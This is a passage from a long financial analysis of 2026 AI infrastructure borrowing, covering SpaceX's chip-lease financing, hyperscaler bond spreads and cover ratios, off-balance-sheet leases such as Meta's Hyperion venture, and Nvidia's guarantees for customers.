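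Under this structure, the debt now ends at about the time the chips become outdated, but it lasts longer than the customers' commitments. If computing capacity remains scarce, SpaceX can renew the contracts or find new customers. Otherwise, it will have to pay the rent from Starlink's income or from savings.

An earlier deal suggests that lenders care more about the finances of the company renting the chips than about the chips themselves. In January, Apollo (2026) announced $3.5 billion of financing toward a $5.4 billion purchase of computing equipment for xAI. Catenaa's *Apollo Nets $250Mn In Paper Profits From xAI Support* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Apollo had bought about $3.5 billion of xAI debt at 99 cents on the dollar, with a coupon of 10%. The debt's price rose to as much as 106 cents when xAI and SpaceX announced their merger, which gave xAI a much richer parent but did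 not change the chips.

In *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors lists three things that can support an investment-grade rating on chip debt: the borrower's standing, the contracts the chips will serve, or the supplier's credit. SpaceX's lease depends mainly on the borrower's standing, so investors who buy the trust's bonds because chips secure them are mostly lending to SpaceX.

### What the lenders charge, and who shares the risk

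The trust's lenders charge much more than SpaceX's June bondholders did. The largest part of the bond sale, about $25.2 billion, yielded 8.259%, compared with an average of 5.95% for US investment-grade bonds that day. Another $4.37 billion, due in 2031, yielded 7.666%, a spread of 290 basis points. SpaceX's ordinary five-year bond, which had no chips as security, had a spread of 110 basis points in June.

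The new lenders also demanded more than the 7.45% that Oracle, which has a lower credit rating, had agreed to pay on five-year bonds earlier in November. AI-related shares and bonds fell during the month, which may explain some of the difference. Davis Hebert, head of technology research at CreditSights, told reporters that some clients had lost money on the June bonds and were suspicious of the new deal, so the bankers offered a wide spread to attract more traditional investors, 财联社 reports.

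A spread of 290 basis points would cover losses from a default rate of about 4.8% a year if lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar, or more than 10% if they recovered the 73 cents in the example above. Either rate is well above what SpaceX's default swaps implied in July. Part of the spread compensates lenders for an unfamiliar structure, but they still seem to have negotiated fairly tough terms, which is some evidence against a debt bubble in November.

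The June bondholders are in a weaker position. They lent to SpaceX before it promised $43.6 billion of rent plus interest, and their coupons did not rise when it did. They have no claim on the trust's chips, and SpaceX will pay their interest from the same cash as the rent, though Fitch evidently thought it could pay both.

The trust pays Nvidia for these chips at delivery, so Nvidia could lose later orders from SpaceX but not this payment. Ehsan adds that a few private lenders, including PIMCO and the investment firm Sixth Street, keep appearing in such deals. If AI spending falters, these lenders could lose money on several deals at once, and so could the pension savers and insurance customers whose money they manage.

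## Bond sales by Amazon, Alphabet and Meta after June

Investors were more demanding when Amazon sold bonds three weeks after Nvidia. The large cloud companies kept borrowing heavily for the rest of the year, but lenders charged them more. Microsoft paid spreads of 45, 65 and 95 basis points on the five-, ten- and 30-year bonds it sold at the end of October. Nvidia, which has a slightly lower credit rating, had paid 35, 50 and 65 in June.

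The table lists the main sales, with Nvidia's and two from the spring for comparison. Dollar spreads are over Treasury bonds and euro spreads are over mid-swaps, a standard benchmark rate in Europe, so the two are not directly comparable.

| Date (2026) | Borrower | Size (billion) | Cover ratio | Spread on a long bond (basis points) | Concession (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Amazon | $37 | 3.2 | – | – |
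| April | Meta | $25 | 3.8 | about 130 | – |
| June 15 | Nvidia | $25 | 3.4 | 65 (30-year) | – |
| July 7 | Amazon | $25 | 2.5 | 145 (40-year, first guidance) | 18–21 on the longest bonds |
| August 6 | Alphabet | about $25 | – | – | – |
| October 29 | Microsoft | $25 | over 4 | 95 (30-year) | about 21 on the 30-year bond |
| November 2 | Alphabet | €6 | 2.8 | 185 (due 2045) | – |
| November 3 | Meta | $15 | 3.9 | 220 (30-year) | about 18 (average for AI borrowers) |
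| November 4 | Meta | €9 | 5.9 | 263 (due 2044) | – |

### Amazon's July sale

Bank of America called Amazon's $25 billion bond sale a "surprise", according to Gerut's *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield* (2026). 金融界's *亚马逊年发债超千亿，250亿新债需求腰斩，全球AI债券规模达3350亿美元* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports that orders peaked at $62 billion, about half of what Amazon had drawn in March. The March sale was also 50% larger, so the ratio of orders to bonds sold fell less sharply, from 3.2 to 2.5. To sell its longest bonds, Amazon had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield. Bank of America judged the sale the weakest by a hyperscaler since Meta's in October 2025 and wrote that "investors are pushing back", though it did not think the pushback was serious yet.

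Amazon could easily afford the concession. Even 21 basis points on the whole $25 billion would cost about $53 million a year, and its operations had brought in $148.5 billion over the 12 months to March. People who already owned hyperscaler bonds had more reason for concern, because spreads on those bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day.

People familiar with the sale said that it covered Amazon's dollar needs for 2026 and that the company would sell no more debt that year. They added that later sales would depend on the market. Like Oracle's statement in February, this could reassure buyers, though Amazon did not say it publicly.

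Amazon seems to have sold no more dollar bonds after July, at least up to early November. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*, counts $182 billion of bonds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had sold in the United States by October 30. Amazon's March and July sales account for $62 billion, and Meta, Microsoft and Oracle for $25 billion each. The remaining $45 billion is exactly what Alphabet had sold in dollars, according to Matt Brill (2026) in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, which leaves no room for another Amazon sale. 李 names Amazon among the companies that sold $67 billion of bonds in the following days, but the known sales by the other four already add up to that sum.

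It is less clear whether Amazon has sold bonds in other currencies since July. Gerut put the company's borrowing for the year at $92 billion just after the July sale, and Brill's figures come to about $99 billion. The difference could be such a sale, or the two totals may count different things.

### Slok's cover ratios

A week after Amazon's sale, Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, published a series of cover ratios for the hyperscalers' bonds. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*, reports that the ratio fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July. The ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point, so investors had not lost interest in corporate bonds generally. Slok concluded that the hyperscalers might have to offer wider spreads.

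Slok's figures are better evidence that cover fell than of how far it fell. Orders for Amazon's July sale peaked at 2.5 times the amount sold, so Slok may have counted orders at the close. If Amazon's order book shrank by the usual 18.6%, about $50 billion of orders remained, or twice the amount sold. One or two sales can also sway a monthly figure for five companies. February's figure included Oracle's bonds, which drew orders for 5.2 times the amount sold. Apollo also lends to AI companies and earns more when they have to pay more to borrow, though that doesn't make Slok's numbers wrong.

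Investors ordered more than four times the amount of bonds Microsoft offered in October, according to Söderlund's *Storslam för Microsoft* (2026). In November, they ordered 3.9 times what Meta offered in dollars, almost the same ratio as in April, but borrowers were paying more by then. 观点网's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026), which reports the November orders, also says the spread on Meta's longest bond was nearly 90 basis points wider than in April.

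### From August to the autumn

Alphabet priced its next sale on August 6, according to 智通财经's *微软(MSFT.US)时隔9年重返美国投资级债市 拟筹250亿美元加码AI投资* (2026). It raised about $25 billion, judging by two counts of the five companies' US bond sales. The asset manager Vanguard counted $132 billion through the end of July, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, and Atkins counted $182 billion through three months later. Microsoft accounts for half of that $50 billion increase, which leaves $25 billion for Alphabet.

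Alphabet sold the bonds two weeks after reporting its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004, but it could still borrow on a scale few companies have matched.

By September most companies were paying historically narrow spreads, but the bonds of some hyperscaler-type borrowers rated AA or A traded like those of BBB or even junk-rated companies. John Queen, who manages bonds at Capital Group, called this "a tale of two markets" in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*.

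Queen didn't expect the gap to close soon, because a company that expects AI to return 30% to 50% a year hardly cares about paying 50 or 100 basis points more to borrow. It will keep selling bonds, so an investor who likes today's spread may do better by waiting. If enough investors reason this way, spreads widen even if no one doubts that the companies will repay their debt.

### Sixty-seven billion dollars in a week

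In October, worldwide corporate bond sales passed their pandemic-era record. Ehsan (2026) attributes this to AI in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*. Between October 29 and November 4, Microsoft, Alphabet, Oracle and Meta raised about $67 billion in five sales. Microsoft borrowed less than a day after Goldman Sachs predicted that it would not need to that quarter.

Microsoft is a useful test because its credit is in so little doubt. It has the highest rating from both Moody's and S&P, which among public American companies only Johnson & Johnson shares. It had not sold investment-grade bonds in the United States for more than nine years, so investors should have wanted more of its debt. But its new 30-year bond had a spread of 95 basis points, while an old Microsoft bond due a year later was trading at 74. That implies a concession of about 21 basis points, though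 the old bond has a lower coupon and may not trade often enough to be a precise guide. The old bond's spread had widened by about 15 basis points during October.

Microsoft's terms look good compared with 2017, when it paid a spread of 85 basis points on ten-year bonds. In October it paid 65. The new bonds traded only 2 to 3 basis points wider the next morning, after disappointing news from Amazon and Intel.

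Meta had a harder time selling bonds. Its 30-year dollar bond had a spread of 220 basis points, even after the banks cut the spread by 30 during the day. SpaceX, with credit ratings several steps lower, had paid 175 in June. An investor who bought a 30-year Meta bond in April at a spread of 130 basis points would have lost about 11% of its value from the wider spread alone.

The next day Meta sold its first euro bonds and drew €53 billion of orders, a European record for a company. Alphabet had sold €6 billion two days earlier and drawn just over €17 billion of orders. In *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, Ehsan (2026) compares bonds of similar maturity and finds that Meta's spreads over the benchmark rate were 1.39 to 1.50 times Alphabet's. The title overstates the gap in borrowing costs, because both companies also pay the benchmark rate itself. Meta's full yields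 were 1.07 to 1.14 times Alphabet's. Lenders still considered Meta riskier, even though its cover ratio (orders divided by the amount sold) was twice Alphabet's. The company with the higher cover ratio was also the one considered riskier when Oracle and Nvidia sold bonds earlier in the year.

AI borrowers paid an average concession of about 18 basis points in the first days of November, while other companies paid less than 7. AI borrowers had averaged about 8 since the start of 2025.

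### Too many bonds or too much risk?

Investors may demand wider spreads because they already own too much of the same companies' debt, or because they doubt they will be repaid. If the cause is oversupply, spreads should narrow once the companies borrow less, and lenders who kept their bonds will have earned extra interest without taking on more credit risk. If the cause is credit risk, the extra interest may be too small to compensate for it.

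Supply has grown. By Vanguard's count, the five companies sold 2% of new US investment-grade bonds in 2024, 6% in 2025 and 11% in the first seven months of 2026. Many funds limit how much they hold of any one company, so once they reach that limit they have to turn down even a borrower they trust. In July, JPMorgan's strategists attributed the wider spreads to investors trying to price in the faster pace of borrowing. Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank also thought worries about credit quality might be overblown, since most of the debt came from companies with low leverage and rising earnings.

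Ratings mostly support the same view. Microsoft and Alphabet had stable outlooks in the autumn. Moody's gave Meta's November bonds its fourth-highest grade, Aa3, and expected the company to keep more cash than debt, according to the Reuters report *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). But S&P had changed its outlook on Meta to negative on October 30, and rating agencies often react later than the market. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* reports that in July Moody's called most hyperscalers' finances very strong but saw "a material shift in the structure of their balance sheets".

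In September, Slok made the case for credit risk using the prices of credit default swaps, which insure against default. Selling many new bonds should lower bond prices, but it gives nobody a direct reason to pay more for this insurance. The cost of insuring the hyperscalers' debt had still risen, while the cost of insuring banks' debt had stayed steady, even though banks sell more bonds than any other industry. Slok concluded that investors were changing their minds about the hyperscalers' finances.

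This argument is good but less decisive than it looks. Banks have sold huge amounts of bonds for decades, and funds have had time to make room for them, whereas the hyperscalers' sales multiplied within two years. A fund or bank with too much Meta debt might also buy swaps as protection instead of selling its bonds, in which case the supply of bonds would raise swap prices too. Axios points out that swaps on Apple, which has not spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, were the cheapest among the technology giants. Apple fits either explanation, because it has avoided both the spending and the borrowing.

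A rough comparison of Meta's bonds and default swaps suggests that oversupply was not the main reason for its wider spreads. If it were, the bonds should have paid noticeably more than the swaps. Meta's five-year dollar bonds paid about 110 basis points over Treasuries, assuming Treasury yields had moved little since Microsoft's sale a few days earlier. Its default swaps cost 116 basis points in late October, according to Bloomberg figures in InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). The 30-year bonds could be different, because their buyers are mostly insurers and pension funds and there may not be enough of them.

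The euro sales are better evidence. Alphabet had borrowed about $80 billion in 2026 before November and Meta $25 billion, so on supply alone Alphabet should have paid the wider spread. But Meta paid a much wider spread than Alphabet. Its lack of a record in euros and the previous day's dollar sale probably widened the spread somewhat, but its lower ratings and S&P's new warning are a more plausible explanation for such a large gap.

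Microsoft, however, had to offer a concession as large as a weaker company's, though hardly anyone doubts that it can repay its debt. Its bankers began marketing its 40-year bond at about the same spread as comparable Alphabet and Amazon bonds, despite Microsoft's higher credit rating. The supply of bonds therefore seems to have raised borrowing costs for every large AI borrower, with doubts about credit determining how much more Meta and Oracle had to pay than the others.

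Lenders can doubt a company's credit without expecting it to default. Assuming the same 40-cent recovery as before, the premium on Meta's swaps would cover losses from a default rate of 1.9% a year, and its 30-year spread would cover 3.7%. Both rates are far above any on record for investment-grade companies. On those numbers, lenders to Meta were charging enough in November, and more clearly so than in April.

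### The latest cash flows

The hyperscalers needed the money because their capital expenditure had exceeded their operating cash flow. Goldman found that the five companies' combined free cash flow was negative in the third quarter. In June, analysts had expected capital expenditure only to match operating cash flow for the year.

Amazon's free cash flow had already fallen to $1.2 billion in the 12 months to March, from $25.9 billion a year earlier, although its operating cash flow rose by 30%. Meta reported a deficit of $2.12 billion in the autumn. Microsoft spent more than $50 billion on capital projects in the quarter to September. It expected to spend about $170 billion in its fiscal year and told investors that the pace would increase after that.

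The companies can still pay their debts. If Amazon paid 5.5% a year on all of the $99 billion it borrowed in 2026, the interest would take less than 4% of its operating cash flow. That makes Amazon a hedge borrower as long as it can stop building.

Meta also announced a share sale in late October that could reach $97.5 billion, including $25 billion of ordinary shares at $625 each, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026). Its two bond sales in November increased its debt from about $84 billion to $109 billion. If Meta completes the share sale, it will have raised far more from shareholders than from those bonds, which would protect its bondholders as Oracle's share sales did.

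### Brill's case that credit sets the pace

Brill, who heads North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, argued on November 30 that lenders may now determine how fast companies can build AI. Borrowed money increasingly pays for the chips, buildings and power, so construction can continue at this speed only if bond investors keep buying. He also saw lenders becoming more demanding, as they sought earlier repayment, preferred finished data centers to building sites and asked for stronger claims on leases and equipment.

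Brill does not predict a crisis. He calculated that since the end of 2024 the hyperscalers' debt had grown by $365 billion and their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization by $323 billion. New debt was about 1.1 times new earnings. This is another reason to doubt ZeroHedge's June claim that the companies' gross leverage doubled from 0.9 to 1.8. If it started at 0.9 on the usual definition, borrowing at that ratio could not have raised it above 1.1.

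But those earnings leave out depreciation, which is a real cost for companies that have to keep replacing chips. Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive by 2029. That would require earnings to keep growing by about 30% a year and capital expenditure to level off. In July, analysts expected capital expenditure to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.08 trillion in 2027 and then level off a little below $1.2 trillion. Their 2026 figure may already be too low, because Goldman's estimate that the year's bonds equaled 36% of capital expenditure implies spending of about $820 billion.

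Queen's remark about high expected returns is the best objection to Brill. An extra percentage point of interest on the $440 billion of bonds that Goldman expects the five companies to sell in 2027 would cost them $4.4 billion a year, which is small compared with their capital expenditure of more than $1 trillion. The cost of borrowing will hardly slow their spending.

However, a limit on how much investors will lend could slow the companies. If investors bought only half of those bonds, the companies would have to find $220 billion elsewhere or build less. A share sale like Meta's is another way to raise money, but it is expensive for existing shareholders, and smaller data center builders may not have that option. Brill's argument is therefore strongest for weaker borrowers and for a bond market that closes altogether. He has a financial interest, since Invesco may own these companies'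 bonds and he is holding back cash in the hope of buying more at lower prices.

### How much AI debt there was

Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they count different things.

| What the estimate includes | Counted up to | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers, bonds sold in the United States (Atkins) | October 30 | 182 |
| Five hyperscalers, bonds in all currencies (Goldman, in 李) | November 4 | 296 |
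| AI-related bonds worldwide (金融界) | July 8 | 335 |
| AI-related bonds and loans worldwide (Goldman, in Axios) | Late July | 489 |

The first two estimates are consistent, since Oracle's and Meta's November sales bring the dollar total to $207 billion and the remaining $89 billion or so came from bonds in other currencies. The hyperscalers have sold bonds abroad partly because American investors already hold so much of their debt.

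Morgan Stanley, the source of ZeroHedge's $236 billion figure for the first five months, had forecast nearly $570 billion for the full year. AI borrowers have passed that forecast on Goldman's broad measure, since Alphabet's August sale and the $67 billion of autumn sales would alone raise its July figure to about $581 billion. Morgan Stanley's own count was probably lower if it left out most loans. Adding the same sales and the $44 billion of SpaceX chip financing to the $335 billion figure from July gives about $471 billion, before any smaller deals.

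Several forecasts for 2026 were too low, and the one that looked alarming in June was not an exaggeration. Ma reported in July that the five hyperscalers were expected to issue $175 billion of debt that year, which was too low, as was Goldman's forecast. Goldman now expects about $740 billion in 2027, with $440 billion from the five companies and $300 billion for individual data center projects. It says the companies rushed to borrow in the autumn because they had run short of free cash flow and because some of them were borrowing early for 2027, knowing that investors might not always be so willing to lend.

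### The November fall in AI stocks

The companies were right to hurry, because on November 5, the day after Meta's euro sale, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, the worst day for technology shares since the pandemic. Democrats had won both houses of Congress and several governorships, and many of the winners had promised to restrict data centers. Shareholders lost more than $3 trillion that day, ten times what bondholders would have lost if every bond the five hyperscalers had sold in 2026 had become worthless.

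Bond prices moved much less, although bond investors had been getting nervous for longer. On November 4, average investment-grade spreads closed at about 89 basis points, just under their March high of 93, and Goldman expected them to pass that high within weeks. A rise of 10 basis points would cost a typical bond fund around 0.7%. Brill put the average in the high 70s at the end of November, which suggests the broad market reacted little to the shock. However, he may have used a different index, and his spread figure may be old, since his totals for the year leave out Microsoft's and Meta's autumn sales.

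By early November 2026, after ten months of record bond sales, US investment-grade bonds had returned just 0.1 percentage points more than Treasuries for the year. Falling prices had offset nearly all the extra interest, which reduced returns for savers in ordinary bond funds.

Limits on data centers would also affect shareholders and lenders differently. Goldman's economists thought federal restrictions were unlikely but saw a risk of local bans that could affect about 45% of planned US capacity. A ban would somewhat reduce growth at Microsoft or Alphabet, which matters to shareholders, but it would also leave the companies with more cash and less need to borrow. Lenders to a half-built data center would get no such offsetting benefit.

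## Leases, guarantees and Nvidia's support for its customers

Bonds are only part of what the companies building AI data centers have promised to pay. In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven technology companies, nearly four times their reported debt. In June, ZeroHedge had put the total at $1.8 trillion and called such commitments a possible time bomb under the AI boom.

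### From $1.8 trillion to more than $3 trillion

Several organizations have added up these promises. In February, Moody's found that the five large cloud companies, here including Oracle, had $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Fortune (2026). Morgan Stanley, the source of ZeroHedge's total, had added the chip designer Broadcom to its list by August, when Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reported a new count. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Fed's figure, which came from a new section of its Financial Stability Report. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) then rebuilt that figure from the seven companies' filings.

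| Month (2026) | Count | Companies | Leases not yet begun ($ billion) | Purchase contracts and guarantees ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Moody's, in Fortune | Five cloud companies | 662 | – |
| June | Morgan Stanley, in Langer | The five and Nvidia | 822 | 982 (purchases only) |
| August | Morgan Stanley, in Axios | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | 1,100 | 1,700 (purchases only) |
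| November | Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | The same seven | over 1,000 | over 2,000 |
| November | Cape Fear Advisors | The same seven | 1,140 | 2,040 |

Some of the growth since June comes from adding Broadcom and counting guarantees. The leases, which are easier to compare, rose by about two thirds between February and August. Microsoft's leases rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year, according to 9fin, a news service for the debt markets.

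Bond sales are therefore a poor guide to how much a company has promised to pay. Amazon sold about $99 billion of bonds in 2026 and Microsoft sold $25 billion. But an earlier count by Real Investment Advice, an investment adviser's blog, put Amazon's off-balance-sheet total at about $210 billion, the smallest of the five, and Microsoft's at $339 billion.

### How these promises differ from borrowed money

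ZeroHedge argued that investors should add the purchase commitments to the companies' planned capital expenditure to see what AI would cost. This counts the money for chips and servers twice. A cloud company that plans $100 billion of capital expenditure next year, and has already ordered $60 billion of chips for delivery that year, will spend $100 billion, not $160 billion, though the order makes the plan harder to change.

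Other purchases never become capital expenditure and may have little to do with AI. Alphabet's purchase total of $707 billion, the largest of the seven, includes contracts for energy and content. Nvidia's orders for memory become a cost of the chips it sells.

When a cloud company leases a building, the landlord pays for it, and the company's capital expenditure often excludes it. Langer reprints Morgan Stanley estimates that including finance leases, the kind most like a purchase, would raise Microsoft's capital expenditure for fiscal 2026 from 33% of sales to 44%, and Oracle's from 76% to as much as 101%. ZeroHedge was right that the usual spending figures leave out these costs.

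It was less careful with a third item, about $110 billion owed for equipment the companies had already received, because accounts payable already appear on the balance sheet. The payables do show that suppliers are helping to finance the building, since the time Oracle took to pay its bills had risen by 370% and the times for Meta and Microsoft by about 70%.

A bondholder has already handed over the money, but a landlord or supplier still has to deliver something, so a tenant doesn't owe rent on a data center that the developer never finishes. A customer can also try to renegotiate an order, as Axios points out, while a borrower usually needs bondholders' consent to change a bond's terms. If a tenant goes bankrupt, American law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth, while a bondholder can claim the whole principal.

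Still, many of these contracts are "take-or-pay", so the customer must pay whether or not it wants the goods. They would matter most if AI revenue disappointed and a cloud company wanted to stop building. The company could cancel spending it had only planned and use the cash to repay debt, but it would have to keep paying for chips and buildings it had contracted for, even if it no longer needed them.

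The leases alone look affordable for the group. If they last 15 years on average, $1.14 trillion comes to $76 billion a year, about a tenth of the $734 billion in operating cash flow that PIMCO's estimates imply for 2026. The purchase contracts are a larger burden and probably fall due sooner. The lease totals exclude some costs, such as rent that varies with use, which makes up more than 10% of lease costs at Amazon, 25% at Meta and 30% at Alphabet.

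Guarantees made up only $115 billion of the $3.18 trillion that Cape Fear Advisors counted, or about 4%. Alphabet guaranteed the most, $51.4 billion, followed by Broadcom with $29 billion and Meta with $28 billion. Much of Alphabet's total supports data center builders with weak credit, such as TeraWulf and Cipher Digital, which can borrow more cheaply because of Alphabet's guarantees. Though small, guarantees come closest to the danger ZeroHedge described, because a guarantor has to pay when another company fails and may get nothing useful in return.

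### Meta's Hyperion data center

Hyperion, a data center campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, shows how a company can use borrowed money without reporting it as debt. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, an analysis from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the usual arrangement. A new company, funded mostly by outside investors, owns the data center. The cloud company keeps a minority stake in the new company, signs a long lease and may add guarantees.

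Meta announced its version in October 2025. It put the land and unfinished buildings into a joint venture and kept 20%, while funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80%. The venture expected to spend about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Meta would manage the construction and then rent the whole campus.

The borrower is Beignet Investor, a company that holds the Blue Owl funds' share. It sold about $27 billion of bonds maturing in 2049, and PIMCO bought most of them. The bonds and the investors' own money made up the $30 billion total reported by Awesome Capital (2025), an investment blog that also repeats The Wall Street Journal's name for the deal, "Frankenstein financing". Once the campus opens, Meta will pay rent to the joint venture, which will pass most of it to Beignet to pay the bondholders.

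Meta's first lease lasts only four years, although it can renew. This lets Meta leave if it needs less computing power than expected. The short term also keeps its reported lease obligation small, because Meta has not promised to pay rent for the whole life of the bonds.

Lenders were unlikely to finance a 24-year bond backed only by a four-year lease, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and the campus is then worth less than a set amount, Meta pays the joint venture the difference, up to about $28 billion.

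For example, Meta might leave after four years, when the guaranteed value was a hypothetical $26 billion. If another company would pay $16 billion for the empty campus, Meta would owe $10 billion. If nobody wanted it, Meta would owe the full $26 billion. The guarantee's actual limit of $28 billion is slightly more than Beignet borrowed, so it could cover nearly all the bondholders' losses.

If demand for AI computing fell, other users would be hard to find, as they would be for SpaceX's chips, so Meta's freedom to leave may be worth little when Meta most wants to leave.

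Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment "not probable". That may be a fair judgment, but bondholders care about the unlikely case in which Meta has to pay, and they seem to have lent mainly on Meta's credit. S&P rated Beignet's bonds A+, one step below Meta. Including the $27 billion would have raised Meta's total debt in November from $109 billion to about $136 billion.

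The structure costs Meta more than issuing its own bonds would. Beignet's bonds paid a spread of about 225 basis points, while Meta's own 40-year bonds paid 110 later the same month. On $27 billion, the difference is about $310 million a year. Meta ultimately pays this through the rent, in exchange for the option to leave and lower reported debt.

Hyperion's lenders have one advantage over lenders financing SpaceX's chips, which will soon be out of date. Meta buys Hyperion's chips itself, and Beignet's money pays for buildings and power connections, which could remain useful long after the first chips are worthless.

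### Nvidia as investor and tenant

Nvidia supports its customers by buying shares in them, renting computing power from them and guaranteeing some of their payments.

On July 26, 2026, Nvidia owned $42.8 billion of shares in public companies and $51.2 billion of stakes in private ones (Nvidia, 2026). These holdings totaled $93.9 billion, up from $35.1 billion six months earlier and nearly three times Nvidia's debt. Purchases minus sales added about $35 billion, and rising prices added the other $24 billion.

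These investments include stakes in companies other than customers, such as Intel, a chipmaker that Nvidia works with, but many depend on the AI boom. The $23.7 billion of gains made up 17% of Nvidia's pre-tax profit for the half-year. In a slump, they would turn into losses just as chip sales fell.

By July, Nvidia had promised to rent $29 billion of computing power, more than double the $13.7 billion of a year earlier, according to a summary of its filing by Hudson Labs, a financial research company. Some of this is an ordinary business cost, since Nvidia uses cloud computing for its own research, but some also protects customers. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell through April 2032, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. CoreWeave builds that capacity with Nvidia's chips, so the agreement made it safer for CoreWeave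 to buy more of them.

Hudson Labs also lists new revenue-sharing arrangements with cloud companies. In these deals, part of what Nvidia earns depends on what its partner earns from renting out chips. This helps partners that can't pay as much upfront, but Nvidia takes on some of the risk that the chips will sit idle.

### The guarantee for OpenAI's data center

Nvidia's largest promise to support a customer is the guarantee it signed on August 17 for a campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans to build data centers there with 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and OpenAI will rent them. If OpenAI becomes insolvent, or misses a payment and does not make it up, Nvidia may have to pay up to $105 billion.

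Nvidia's guarantee takes effect only as each lease begins, so its exposure will grow as the campus fills up and shrink over 20 years as OpenAI pays its rent. If all the leases began together and the guarantee's limit then fell evenly, Nvidia could still owe about $79 billion after five years. The campus also needs power plants, and SB Energy says it has no agreement with any government body on paying for them.

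Chip sales help explain why Nvidia would take the risk. Huang told analysts in August 2025 that Nvidia received about $35 billion for each gigawatt of data center. At that rate, equipping the Ohio campus would bring in nearly $150 billion. At a gross margin of 75%, about $112 billion would remain after the cost of making the equipment, slightly more than the most Nvidia could owe under the guarantee. But OpenAI might have bought many of these chips for another campus anyway, in which case Nvidia took on the risk for a much smaller gain.

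Neither ZeroHedge's total nor Cape Fear Advisors' $3.18 trillion includes this guarantee, because Nvidia signed it after the periods those totals cover. Adding it nearly doubles the seven companies' guarantees to $220 billion, which is about 7% of the new total.

Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November. Supplier commitments account for $390 billion, or about ten months of revenue at the latest pace. The Ohio guarantee and the July figure for cloud computing would make up $134 billion of the remaining $150 billion.

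Nvidia could survive heavy losses on its support for customers. If the stakes it held in July had become worthless and it had also owed the full $105 billion it guaranteed, the loss of $199 billion would have been less than its shareholders' equity of $229 billion. Its operating income was $77.5 billion in the October quarter, and at that rate it would cover the guarantee in about four months. But a collapse large enough to cause both losses would also reduce that income and leave Nvidia with parts it had committed to buy and no longer needed. Its commitments to suppliers are still the larger danger for its bondholders.

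### The $500 billion program

In August 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for customers to buy its chips. The National published Bloomberg's report of the plan on August 11 as *Nvidia turns to Wall Street giants to raise $500bn for AI infrastructure* (2026).

The $500 billion figure was a target. 金融界's *英伟达(NVDA.US)5000亿美元AI融资局复盘* (2026), a late-September review of the deal, says that the firms had signed no financings when Nvidia announced the plan and that it was unclear where the round figure came from. Goldman, Blackstone and Apollo had worked on the idea in secret for months but made slow progress. Huang decided to make it public and brought in the other three firms only days before the announcement.

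金融界 gives two reasons for the hurry. Huang wanted to assure Nvidia's shareholders that wealthy institutions were ready to finance customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia also wanted to depend less on cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, many of which are designing their own chips. An AI developer may want as many chips as Microsoft but has much weaker credit, so somebody has to reassure its lenders.

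Nvidia offered to do this in some cases by guaranteeing up to 25% of the chips' residual value, meaning what they will be worth at the end of the financing. The size of the guarantee depends heavily on what the 25% is a percentage of. Lenders usually state such guarantees as a share of the original price, but the phrase could also mean a quarter of the value that the lenders expected the chips to have.

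For example, a developer might borrow to buy $10 billion of chips. Its lenders expect the chips to lose 25% of their value each year and be worth $3.2 billion after four years. If the chips instead lose 40% a year and the developer fails at that point, the lenders can sell them for only $1.3 billion, $1.9 billion less than they expected.

| What Nvidia guarantees | Nvidia's limit | Nvidia pays | Lenders lose |
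|---|---|---|---|
| Chips will be worth at least 25% of their original price | $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| A quarter of the expected residual value | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion |

If Nvidia gave the maximum guarantee on $500 billion of chips, it could owe up to $125 billion under the first meaning and about $40 billion under the second. Its actual exposure should be much lower, because Nvidia planned to support only some of the deals and the full program may never happen.

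Either version leaves the lenders with part of the loss, which gives them a reason to check the developer's finances. But the chips lose value mainly because Nvidia keeps selling better ones, so under either version each successful new product could increase what Nvidia owes on the old ones. Nvidia could avoid some payments by releasing new chips more slowly, though that would give competitors a chance to catch up.

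According to 第一财经's summary of the Fed's November report, chip companies often guarantee the residual value of chips used as collateral, and both chip and cloud companies often buy shares in the borrowers.

### Circular financing and Lucent's example

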